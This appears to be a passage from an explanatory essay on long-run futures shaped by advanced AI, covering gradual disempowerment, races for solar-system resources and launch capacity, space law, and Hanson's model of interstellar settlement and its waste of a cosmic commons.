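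Speed is a separate threat to democratic control. The researcher Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not carry over to vast AI workforces. A court that takes a year to rule would do little to restrain a government whose AI staff can reorganise a ministry overnight. Deger Turan, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track such changes. The hard part is measuring what a group of people wants and whether the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something else.

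### Whether AI advisers could raise the alarm

Another hope is that trustworthy AI advisers would foresee the danger and help people agree on a response. Duvenaud and Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, are working on a way to test the forecasting half of this idea. They want to train a language model only on text written up to, say, 1930, and check how much probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. If a method of questioning such models produces accurate forecasts for past decades, people could use it to ask a current model about 2035. Success would be good evidence that AI can foresee slow social change, though a method that works for the 1930s might still fail in an economy run by machines.

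A warning must also arrive in time for slow institutions to act on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Better advice helps with such decisions, but people still have to read it, argue about it and pass any laws needed to act on it. Some steps, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before anyone has the most powerful systems.

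Foresight alone is not enough, either. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* can work out exactly how automation will affect their sales, and they automate anyway. Advisers would have to help rivals make promises they could trust each other to keep. Trials could provide early evidence by having AI systems mediate disputes where both sides have strong reasons to cheat.

### What a state would gain by neglecting its people

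Keeping people comfortable might cost so little that no state would gain much by stopping, and Duvenaud himself accepts that keeping humans alive could be very cheap. If 100 million people each produce $50,000 a year, their country's output is $5 trillion. If machines multiply this 200-fold, the country can give every citizen $50,000 a year for 0.5% of its output. Suppose it reinvests the rest, while an equally large rival gives its people nothing and reinvests everything. As long as the population and the payments stay the same, the cost becomes a shrinking share of the growing economy, and the generous country never falls more than 0.5% behind.

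The result is less comforting if people need a fixed share of something scarce. If the country sets aside 1% of its land for people and output depends on land, it always loses 1% of its output, however productive the machines become. If it grew 9.9% a year while its rival grew 10%, its economy would be about a tenth smaller than its rival's after a century, and the gap would keep widening. Wiblin made the same point about the rising opportunity cost of giving humans space and energy.

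A state that neglects its people could also lose information, because citizens tell a government what is going wrong when they can complain safely and hide it when they are afraid. This loss would matter less if machines did all the work and reported problems themselves. The prices of land and electricity relative to ordinary incomes would be an early sign of whether states stand to gain from neglect. If both become cheaper as the machine economy grows, states have little to gain. If machines start to outbid households for them, the cost of keeping people is rising in the way Duvenaud fears.

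## The race for the resources of the solar system

If machines outbid people for land and electricity on Earth, their owners will have a strong reason to build in space, where both are plentiful. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and humanity produces energy equal to about 0.01% of that sunlight. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts Earth's share at two-billionths, about four times too high, but the error doesn't affect its argument.) A country that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

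Very little of this energy could come back to Earth. According to the same paper, fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Machines in space would therefore have to use nearly all of the energy, for computing, manufacturing and further expansion.

### How a short lead could become permanent

Suppose two countries can each build self-expanding industry, in which robots mine asteroids and turn the material into solar panels, factories and more robots. Each country starts with one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large power station produces. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 58 doublings. If the leader starts L years early and both industries double every d years, the leader's industry stays 2^(L/d) times as large as the follower's until nothing is left to claim. The leader's final share is

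2^(L/d) / (1 + 2^(L/d))

| Doubling time | Share after a one-year lead | Share after a three-year lead | Time for 58 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% | 60% | 290 years |
| 1 year | 67% | 89% | 58 years |
| 6 months | 80% | 98.5% | 29 years |
| 3 months | 94% | 99.98% | 15 years |

A three-year lead would be nearly decisive if industry doubled every few months, but would matter little if it doubled every five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that robot-run industry could double every few years or even months, and perhaps faster still, since some organisms multiply within days.

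The follower could make up for a late start by sending more equipment. With a doubling time of six months, it would need to begin with 64 gigawatts to cancel a three-year lead. It could also copy the leader's better machines, or attack them. The table assumes it does none of these.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why the result might last. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. If everyone stays on Earth, the lead disappears once technology stops improving and the others copy it. But if the country has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, its rivals could stay behind in resources permanently, even after they catch up in technology. This could happen without anyone attacking them or making them poorer. The leader would also be in the best position to send the first ships to other stars.

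The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources, and it sets military responses aside. Both issues matter a great deal. At most of the rates in the table, the 58 doublings would take decades, so rivals would have time to see what is happening and try to stop it.

### The comparison with Russia

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, which it says expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. The 50-fold figure fits a starting date almost a century earlier. The usual estimates give Muscovy about 430,000 square kilometres in 1462 and 2.8 million in 1533, and the Russian Empire about 22 million in 1900, which is a 50-fold increase from 1462 but only an eightfold increase from 1533.

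The comparison with Russia supports the claim that territory lasts. Russia still has about three-quarters of the land it had in 1900, despite two revolutions and the break-up of the Soviet Union. The comparison offers less support for the claim that territory brings dominance, since Russia has about 11% of the world's land but produces only about 2% of the world's output at market exchange rates. But much of Siberia is too cold and remote for many people to live there, which wouldn't be a problem for robots that build more robots.

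Russia also took much of its land by force from people who already lived there. Nobody lives on the asteroids, so a country could claim them without conquering anyone.

### Why rivals might race when they would rather share

Suppose two governments both prefer an orderly division of the solar system, which each values at 10 points. Racing while the other holds back is worth only 8, because the extra resources don't make up for making an enemy. If both race, each gets 5. A government that holds back while the other races gets 0.

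If a government thinks the other will race with probability p, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 8(1 − p) + 5p. Racing is better once p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither government would race if it trusted the other to hold back, but moderate suspicion is enough to start a race. In the example of the two states and their safeguard, by contrast, each state gained by defecting whatever the other did.

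Anything that makes it worse to be late lowers the level of suspicion needed to start a race. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed several such advantages of going first on Forethought's *ForeWord* podcast in November 2026, including access to scarce orbits, more chances to learn from each attempt, experience with space robotics, and equipment made in space that doesn't need to be launched from Earth.

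Orbits that stay above the line between day and night are especially useful for computing, because a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites for a project called Starmind. They would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, and the licence will lapse if SpaceX hasn't launched the first by 2033 (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). For comparison, the world has launched about 28,000 satellites since 1957 (Wall, 2026, *Green light for Starmind*).

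Amazon's satellite company, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's request for 1 million data center satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The objections included the risk of collisions. A latecomer could still use the same region of space but would have to steer around whatever was already there.

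### Will the United States have 99% of launch capacity?

Parrack and Davidson also discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying, though this is a forecast. In 2025, SpaceX carried about 75% of everything sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge. The school's researchers compare this with the East India Company, which had about 72% of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s.

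If everyone else launched no more than in 2025, SpaceX would need to launch about 33 times as much as it did that year to reach 99% of the total. Its Falcon 9 rocket flew about 165 times in 2025. At 17 tonnes a flight, 33 times that mass would be roughly 93,000 tonnes a year, or 620 Starship flights of 150 tonnes each, about twelve a week.

Starship is far from that rate. It reached orbit for the second time on 13 November 2026 and released 26 satellites, but *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* reports that SpaceX called off the planned catch of its booster. The next day the launch tower caught the returning upper stage, which has to be reused many times for launches to be cheap. *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026) reports that this was the first such catch after an orbital flight.

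Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) includes a slow scenario with 1,095 Starship flights in 2031, or three a day. That would give SpaceX about 95% of all mass launched, even if its rivals launched ten times as much as in 2025. A reader commenting on Forethought's podcast about the report, *Will we put data centers in space*, put the chance of daily Starship flights by 2032 below 5%.

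The forecast also depends on how fast rivals improve. China is developing two very large rockets, Long March 9 and Long March 10, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2026). In its May report, Forethought expects Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, to fly between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin, an American company, already flies New Glenn, which carries 45 tonnes. A 99% share might therefore last only a few years. By the formula above, a lead that short would be decisive only if the leader could use it to start industry that doubles within months.

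No such industry exists yet. Starcloud and Google have launched test satellites for AI computing, and a Chinese project has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on some of its 12 satellites. SpaceX plans its first Starmind launches for the third quarter of 2027. All of this hardware is made on Earth, so adding more requires more launches.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that the cost of sending a kilogram into space has fallen from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500, and that SpaceX is aiming for around $10. Forethought's report estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would cost $35 billion over five years if launches cost $100 a kilogram, and $48.2 billion if they cost $250, compared with $37.6 billion for one connected to the grid on Earth. The report forecasts that orbital computing will remain a negligible share of the total before 2030 but could account for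 most new capacity at some point in the 2030s.

### Could the leader lock others out?

A large lead in launches could also have military uses. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system, would include armed satellites that destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. Scoles (2026) reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that complete coverage could take thousands of them.

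An interceptor able to hit a missile soon after launch could probably also hit a rocket carrying satellites. A country with enough interceptors might then decide who gets to use space. Parrack and Davidson discussed whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" this way, and how rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. A country could try any of these methods without matching the American launch rate. Satellites follow predictable paths, and launch sites are large, fixed targets.

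They also considered whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate. If interceptors could stop most of a rival's missiles, the rival might fear a surprise attack and feel pressure to strike before the system was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it. Even if he is right, a rival can't count on this restraint, and a future president could abandon it.

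In April 2026, the US Space Force signed contracts with 12 companies to develop prototypes of the interceptors, but no country has deployed such a system, according to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the interceptor network alone could cost more than $700 billion, while the budget for all of Golden Dome is $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said he won't go ahead with the interceptors unless they are affordable. The Pentagon has dropped SpaceX from the competition to write the software that would coordinate them, though the company still works on other parts of Golden Dome.

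The think tank FPRI (2026) describes the plan as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, an American project from about 35 years ago. One obstacle to that project was the number of launches it required. Starship can carry 60 of SpaceX's newest communications satellites, so if interceptors were the same size, 100 flights could put 6,000 of them in orbit. Starship would make the launches much easier, but the interceptors would still have to work, and at a price Congress would pay.

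### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined, lets every country explore and use space. It also bans national appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Countries must supervise what their companies do in space. Countries may not put nuclear weapons in orbit, but the treaty doesn't mention conventional interceptors.

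Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers material that someone has dug up. No country may own a lunar crater, for example, but on the American reading a company may own any ice it extracts from one, much as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. A company could therefore take everything valuable from a crater without owning the crater itself.

A 2015 US law gives American citizens rights to the space resources they obtain. In 2020, President Trump issued an order encouraging companies to extract them. A senior official at Russia's space agency said the order implied expropriating space and seizing territory on other planets, according to Russian Life's *Ready the Space Force!* (2020). GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* finds no consensus on important aspects of space development.

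The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, reflect the American position that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around sites, where others should coordinate their activities to avoid harmful interference. Whoever reaches the best ice first could therefore get some protection for the site without claiming it.

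Dozens of countries have signed the Accords, but China and Russia have declined. They agreed in 2021 to build an International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole and have invited other countries to join. The United States also plans to land astronauts in the same region, where some craters contain ice. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says most of the Accords would make sensible global norms but calls their language on resource extraction problematic. It suggests that a space committee China created in 2022 for the BRICS group of countries could grow into a rival to the Accords.

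Neither the treaty nor the Accords limit how much a country may take or require it to share the proceeds. A country could surround the Sun with solar collectors without claiming any territory, although nobody else could use the light they collected. Rivals would still have the same reasons to hurry. A country can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that clearer rules could still help, because other countries would be more likely to stop an exclusive grab for resources in time if it plainly broke international law. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept such agreements more easily before they know who will be ahead. But if the space economy doubled every six months, it would grow from 1% of Earth's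 economy to equal it in a little over three years, so governments would need to settle the details and enforcement beforehand.

### Deudney's case against expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophic war more likely. He counts ballistic missiles as space weapons because they travel through space. On that view, one of the most important effects of space technology so far has been to make nuclear war faster and harder to defend against.

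Deudney also fears that a state which controlled orbit by force could rule everyone below it. Settlers who learned to move asteroids could steer one towards Earth. Advocates of settlement often present this ability as a way to protect the planet, but far more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so someone who wanted a collision would have many to choose from. Distant settlers would probably seek independence and might eventually differ from people on Earth biologically as well as politically. They could then become rivals with powerful weapons and no common government. Deudney supports satellites that help people on Earth, scientific missions and arms control, but he wants humanity to hold back from colonising space.

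Many settlement advocates reply that staying on one planet is the greater danger, since a single disaster could kill everyone. The engineer Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, argues in *The Case for Space* (2019) that the belief in limited resources encourages wars, and that access to space would weaken this belief. Access to space might remove some reasons to fight, such as the desire for more land, but not the fear of a neighbour that is growing faster, because military power depends on what each side has relative to the other.

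The insurance argument depends on how much extra danger expansion creates. Suppose each century has a 2% chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth, and a self-sufficient colony would survive half of such disasters. The colony cuts the chance of human extinction to 1%. But if rivalry in space raised the chance of disaster at all, people on Earth would be more likely to die in one, and if it raised the chance above 4%, human extinction would be more likely than it was without the colony.

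Timing also supports Deudney's argument, at least at first. Countries could put weapons in orbit long before a colony could make its own chips, medicines and spare parts. Until it could make them, the colony would not survive the loss of Earth. Self-expanding industry could shorten that wait, but it would also give rivals much more to fight over.

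## Settling other stars: Hanson's model of the frontier

A colony that can make its own chips and spare parts no longer needs Earth, and some of its people might build ships to travel to other stars. The nearest is more than eight years away even at half the speed of light, so nobody on Earth could supervise the settlers there. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out which settlers would lead such an expansion after a very long time.

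Astronomers had mostly relied on intuition about what kind of society would settle the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive societies would destroy themselves, and only peaceful ones with no population growth would last long enough to settle much of it. Others thought life would spread into any space it could reach. Hanson instead offered an economic model in which the settlers at the frontier are those whose way of life carries them outward fastest.

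### What the model assumes

Space is nearly empty, but usable resources are concentrated in "oases" such as stars. Settlers send out "seeds", craft that carry everything a new colony needs to start. Seeds might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. A seed that reaches an unclaimed oasis grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds.

The result depends on four main assumptions:

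- Settlers have varied values, or values that can change, so some of them will try almost any strategy.
- Colonies are independent enough to act on those values.
- Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, which go to whoever arrives first.
- The expansion has lasted long enough for selection to finish its work at the frontier. No group could pull ahead of the leaders by behaving differently without dying out.

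Hanson also assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving and, in the basic version, that all oases are alike.

The second and third assumptions may not hold at first. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about humanity's descendants in a million years, explains when they would begin to hold. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, a later and richer expedition can overtake settlers who break the rules. Once growth slows, settlers who left early are out of reach, and threats or rewards from home no longer affect them. Hanson gives the whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

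### The fastest frontier that can last

Settlers at the leading edge behave as if they were solving this problem:

maximise x / T, subject to R(T − x/v) / (C × A) ≥ 1

- x is the distance from one colony to the next.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, including both growth and flight.
- v is the speed of the seeds, so x/v is the time they spend in flight and T − x/v is the time the colony spends growing.
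- R is the amount of resources a colony has for seeds after growing for that long, once it has paid for the launcher.
- C is the cost of each seed, which depends on how fast and how tough it is.
- A is the number of seeds a colony has to launch, on average, for one to survive the trip.

A colony launches R/C seeds, and an average of R/(CA) survive. The settlers therefore move as fast as they can, counting time spent at each stop, while still leaving at least one surviving descendant per colony.

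Suppose a colony grows for 100 years, then launches a million seeds at half the speed of light. Dust and breakdowns destroy a little under a tenth of the remaining seeds in each light-year, so A = exp(bx), with b = 0.1 per light-year. The colony can choose how far to send the seeds.

| Distance to next colony | Average number of survivors | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 light-years | 6,738 | 0.25 of light speed |
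| 100 light-years | 45 | 0.33 |
| 138 light-years | 1 | 0.37 |
| 150 light-years | 0.3 | 0.375, until the line dies out |

Setting A to a million gives x = ln(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138 light-years. The flight takes 276 years, so each generation takes 376 years and the frontier moves at 138/376, or about 0.37 times the speed of light.

Settlers who jump 100 light-years have 45 daughter colonies each time, but after 100,000 years they are about 3,400 light-years behind the settlers who jump 138, and someone else has already had first choice of every oasis they reach. Settlers who try 150 light-years move slightly faster but lose about 70% of their colonies in each generation, so fewer than one in 100,000 is left after ten generations.

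The constraint holds with equality at the edge because, if settlers there had more than one surviving descendant each, some of them could give up the extra survivors for longer jumps or shorter stops and pull ahead. On average, then, only one of a colony's million seeds founds a new colony, and the rest of the colony's investment is lost. Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own. A frontier that spreads outwards as a sphere needs slightly more than one survivor per colony, because each generation has a larger surface to fill.

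At 0.37 of light speed, settlers would cross the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way in about 270,000 years, or 720 generations. That is plenty of time for selection to act. There would be much less time if seeds could reach distant targets in a single flight, but the 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that they can't do so reliably.

### When to leave, and how tough to make the seeds

A colony has to grow by an average of about 13.8% a year to turn a single seed into a million seeds' worth of resources in 100 years. Waiting another ten years to launch would raise the frontier's speed from 0.367 to 0.371 of light speed if the colony is still growing at 20% a year when the century ends, but would lower it to 0.361 if growth has slowed to 5%. If the risk per light-year is constant, the best time to launch is when the colony's current growth rate has fallen to its average since landing.

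Hanson concludes that if the first settlers want their descendants to stay near the frontier, they should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth here slows down. Over human history, though, growth has tended to speed up.

In *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg (2018) gives a similar reason to grow first. In his example, two groups race to a target 200 light-years away. The stronger group leaves at once and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would arrive after 361 years if it also left at once, but after only 214 if it first collected resources from nearby stars. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years collecting. The stronger group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

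Settlers also have to decide how many resources to put into protecting each seed. If they make seeds twice as penetrating, b halves and A falls to its square root. So a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. In the example above, a colony could replace its million seeds with 1,000 that are twice as penetrating and still expect one to survive 138 light-years. It would be worth putting up to 1,000 times the resources into each.

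The physics of dust gives some support to the exponential formula. Sandberg shows that about exp(σLρ) craft must be sent for one to get through, where σ is the craft's frontal area, L is the length of the trip and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Halving a craft's frontal area therefore makes it twice as penetrating, as does adding enough shielding to halve the number of grains that can destroy it. The blog post *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) describes a hypothetical craft shaped like a long needle, with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload.

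### What happens behind the frontier

Most settled space will eventually be far behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more than what happens at the frontier. Hanson first considers settlers who fall behind through bad luck but still want their descendants to be at the frontier. Others have already claimed many of the good oases, so the latecomers try worse ones and put more resources into finding out which are still free. They also stay longer at each oasis, then send out more seeds at lower speeds. Their numbers grow, but they fall further behind with each generation.

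These settlers won't accept an oasis where growth is too slow, because it would leave them even further behind, so some oases stay empty. When a colony launches its seeds, anyone who stayed wants to follow as soon as possible. Slow projects, such as surrounding a star with solar collectors, don't help in the race. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks.

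The 2008 chapter describes life at the frontier as "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries. Colonies there use up their oases as fast as they can, without regard for what they leave behind. Hanson thinks the colonists' lives would be about as hard as those of most wild animals, or of most people in history, though they could still find happiness and nobility in them. He says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it.

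The chapter also describes the regions behind the frontier differently. If even a few settlers stay at an oasis after the seeds leave, they can develop it slowly and later send seeds to empty oases nearby. Before long the whole region would be full. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the descendants of whoever stayed first could keep it indefinitely.

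Selection at the frontier works against leaving people behind, but only weakly. In the example, a colony that used 1% of its resources for this would launch 990,000 seeds instead of a million, and each jump would be 0.1 light-years shorter. Its descendants would take about two million years to fall one jump behind, which is enough time to cross the galaxy several times.

So the race does not fully determine what most of settled space would be like. That would also depend on which frontier settlers left people behind and what those people wanted. Hanson calls these choices somewhat arbitrary, because little in the race selects for one kind over another. But only the settlers who reached the oases first could make them.

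### Why the sky looks empty

The model might also explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, although there has been plenty of time for one to spread. Hanson cites a 1997 survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, in which local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. If settlers had filled the galaxy, one might expect them to use more of that light. Another search checked 209 such stars for transmissions like those of Earth's most powerful radar and found none.

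But in the wildfire picture, a wave of settlers could have passed long ago. They would have taken whatever supported fast growth and moved on quickly, leaving the starlight unused and a few places untouched. The solar system could be one of those places.

Astronomers could check this explanation's predictions. There should be a "wall" of busy new colonies somewhere, though it may be very far away. Resources that support rapid growth should be missing nearby. There might also be abandoned mines and launchers where those resources used to be, and debris from seeds that failed on the way.

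A slower second wave could have followed and used what the first one left. Hanson calculates that if both waves started from the same place, a second wave at less than 79% of the first one's speed would have reached less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. The first wave might then have been the only one to reach many regions.

The settlers who stay behind are a bigger problem for this explanation, because they would have filled the empty regions. In 2008 Hanson suggested that settlers might be hiding from powerful weapons, but he did not develop the idea. Fast-growing settlers also seem unlikely to leave the solar system alone, since it has plenty of asteroids in steady sunlight.

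A simpler explanation is that no wave has ever passed. Two months after the frontier paper, Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (September 1998) that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the stars must be extremely unlikely. That step might be the origin of life or of complex cells, in which case humanity may already be past the main obstacle. If it is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations like ours before they expand.

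In this second paper Hanson expects settlers to use nearly everything within reach, including backwater systems like ours, and to change them visibly. That is hard to reconcile with a wave that leaves most starlight unused. If the paper is right about the past, we can learn nothing from the empty sky about how settlers behave at a frontier, because we have had none to observe.

Hanson and others have since modelled "loud" aliens, which expand visibly, and "quiet" ones, which don't. Their model allows for many quiet civilisations for every loud one. They also calculated how large the borders of expanding civilisations would look from Earth if astronomers had not yet noticed them.

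### How much a race would burn

Settlers could waste resources on speed. The kinetic energy of a kilogram moving at speed v is (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A seed may also have to carry fuel to slow down at its destination. Sandberg gives the extra mass this would take with a perfect rocket, one that turns matter entirely into light. The third column below is based on that result.

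| Speed | Energy per kilogram launched | Energy per kilogram delivered, with fuel for stopping | Time to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 c² | 5.6 c² | 1,111 years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 c² | 86 c² | 1,010 years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 c² | 955 c² | 1,001 years |

Even the smallest figure, 1.3 c², is almost as much energy as four large power stations produce in a year. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times as much energy, or 11 times as much with fuel for stopping, and saves nine years in about a thousand.

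If the first to arrive gets the whole star, arriving nine years earlier may be worth that much energy to each competitor. But the only gain for the group is that someone starts using the star nine years earlier. If they all spend the energy on extra speed, none of them gains on the others and the energy is gone, which is how settlers might burn a cosmic commons.

Relativity limits how fast it makes sense to fly. Suppose that a seed in the earlier example requires only launch energy, and that faster flight is no more dangerous. At 0.9c, the colony can launch only about 120,000 seeds, but the frontier speeds up from 0.37c to 0.51c. At 0.999c, it can launch only about 7,200, so the jumps are shorter and the frontier slows to 0.47c. The best flight speed is around 0.95c. But the colony puts all its resources into seeds at any of these speeds, and relativity only changes how it divides those resources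 between speed and numbers.

The important quantity is therefore the size of that budget relative to everything the oasis contains, but Hanson doesn't estimate this ratio. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a colony that leaves after a century can have used at most a hundred-millionth of its light. Settlers who can use only starlight and small bodies such as asteroids would leave nearly all of a star's energy behind, but they could use far more of it if they could convert the star's matter directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes fully mature civilisations can.

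One star could power a very large expansion. According to *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, launching trillions of 50-tonne probes towards other galaxies would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. By the kinetic energy formula, a trillion such probes would need about half a year of the Sun's output at 0.9c, and about eight years at 0.999c. By the post's estimates, probes at 0.9c could reach 72% of the volume reachable at light speed, and probes at 0.99c could reach 97%. Settlers who wanted only to reach as much as possible would have little reason to go faster than 0.99c.

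Rivals would still have a reason to use more energy to go faster, because over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion gets a ship there a year earlier. But eventually more energy would no longer help. At about 0.997c, interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron. A thin needle could go faster, but it would also have a limit. Sandberg concludes that powering the fastest feasible expansion would take only a very small share of the resources it could reach.

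Sandberg describes two situations in which the waste could still be large. Settlers might send enormous numbers of probes along a route so dangerous that almost none survive, or rivals already at the maximum speed might keep launching more probes because each one is another chance to win. A race could also lead settlers to use resources too early. Computing takes less energy as the universe cools, and Sandberg estimates that settlers who wait could do up to 10^30 times more computing with the same energy.

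Wei Dai, who commented on Hanson's 1998 paper before it came out, argued in the online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* that settling space was closer to a tragedy of the commons than to dividing a fixed prize. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied, without much confidence, that a tiny share of resources would be enough to send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. Dai first responded with a claim, generated by a language model, that relativity would force racers to turn almost all local matter into propulsion. He then accepted that this was not conclusive and shifted his argument from the speed of the probes to their number.

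In Dai's example, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of their combined spending. In equilibrium, each spends half of what it owns, and they split the second galaxy evenly. Each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed not to race, each could have had a whole one. The waste grows with the number of players. If ten players each owned a tenth of the first galaxy, they would together spend 90% of it.

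The example assumes that using more resources always wins a larger share. That might be true if several ships tend to arrive at about the same time and fight over the oasis. It would be much less true if the first ship to land could hold the oasis with few resources, because extra ships would mainly be insurance against accidents. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests 100 to 1,000 probes for each galaxy as insurance, which one star could easily supply. The amount of waste therefore depends less on how much energy speed requires than on whether a late arrival with more ships can take an oasis from whoever landed first.

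## Whether patient settlers can keep their values and still compete

In Hanson's model, settlers at the frontier put everything they have into the next launch. They could have many different reasons for doing this. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who wanted happy lives could expand just as fast as settlers who wanted only to expand, if they put off the happy lives until the race was over.

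Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, there would be little point in trying to save any of it. But if each side got half and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as a universe that belonged to the Eudaimonians alone.

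### What it costs to carry a purpose

Both sides would send probes that build more probes when they land. Each probe needs AI software, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all. Instructions to create good lives later might add a billionth to this. The data weighs very little compared with the fuel, engines and factory equipment, so Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might slow the journey by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and arrive less than four days after them. Chance collisions and uneven gaps between stars would affect arrival times far more.

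The trillionth is only a guess, but it looks reasonable next to the probe design in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013), in which the self-copying part weighs 30 grams. At the density of DNA, a trillionth of that mass stores about 3.4 gigabytes, enough for thousands of books. The instructions could also be very short and simply tell the colony to obey orders that follow behind the frontier. The Eudaimonians would then have to make sure nobody could forge those orders.

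Even a tiny handicap would matter if the race went on forever. Shulman puts the two home worlds 10 light-years apart, and the Locusts would gain that distance after travelling 10 trillion light-years. In an endless universe, they would eventually surround the Eudaimonians. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe launched today at 99% of light speed could reach only galaxies now within about 13 billion light-years.

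Shulman also expects digital goals to last better than genes do. If each stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, a probe that keeps three copies and goes by the majority will get a given digit wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the risk falls to about one in 10^17. This protects the text of the instructions but not how a mind interprets them, so a colony that learns and argues for a million years might keep every word and still find reasons to do something else.

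Burning resources for speed also brings less benefit as space fills up. When the frontier has covered half its final distance, seven-eighths of the volume is still unclaimed, so a faster start helps many later colonies. At 90% of the distance, only 27% of the volume is left. The last colonies have nowhere left to expand, and Shulman sees no reason why Eudaimonians would burn those colonies' resources.

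Hanson replied that the plan could work for settlers who control a large share of the frontier at the start. But they would have to compete as hard as everyone else and leave their resources untouched until they had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another participant answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

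### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good* (2013), Christiano made a more general version of the argument. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people may have a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. She will gather resources too, or join with others to stop him, rather than spend all her money on happiness today while he expands unchecked. Among people who plan like this, selection favours patience, whatever their goals.

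A family that always saves slightly more than everyone else eventually owns most of the wealth, whatever it plans to do with the money.

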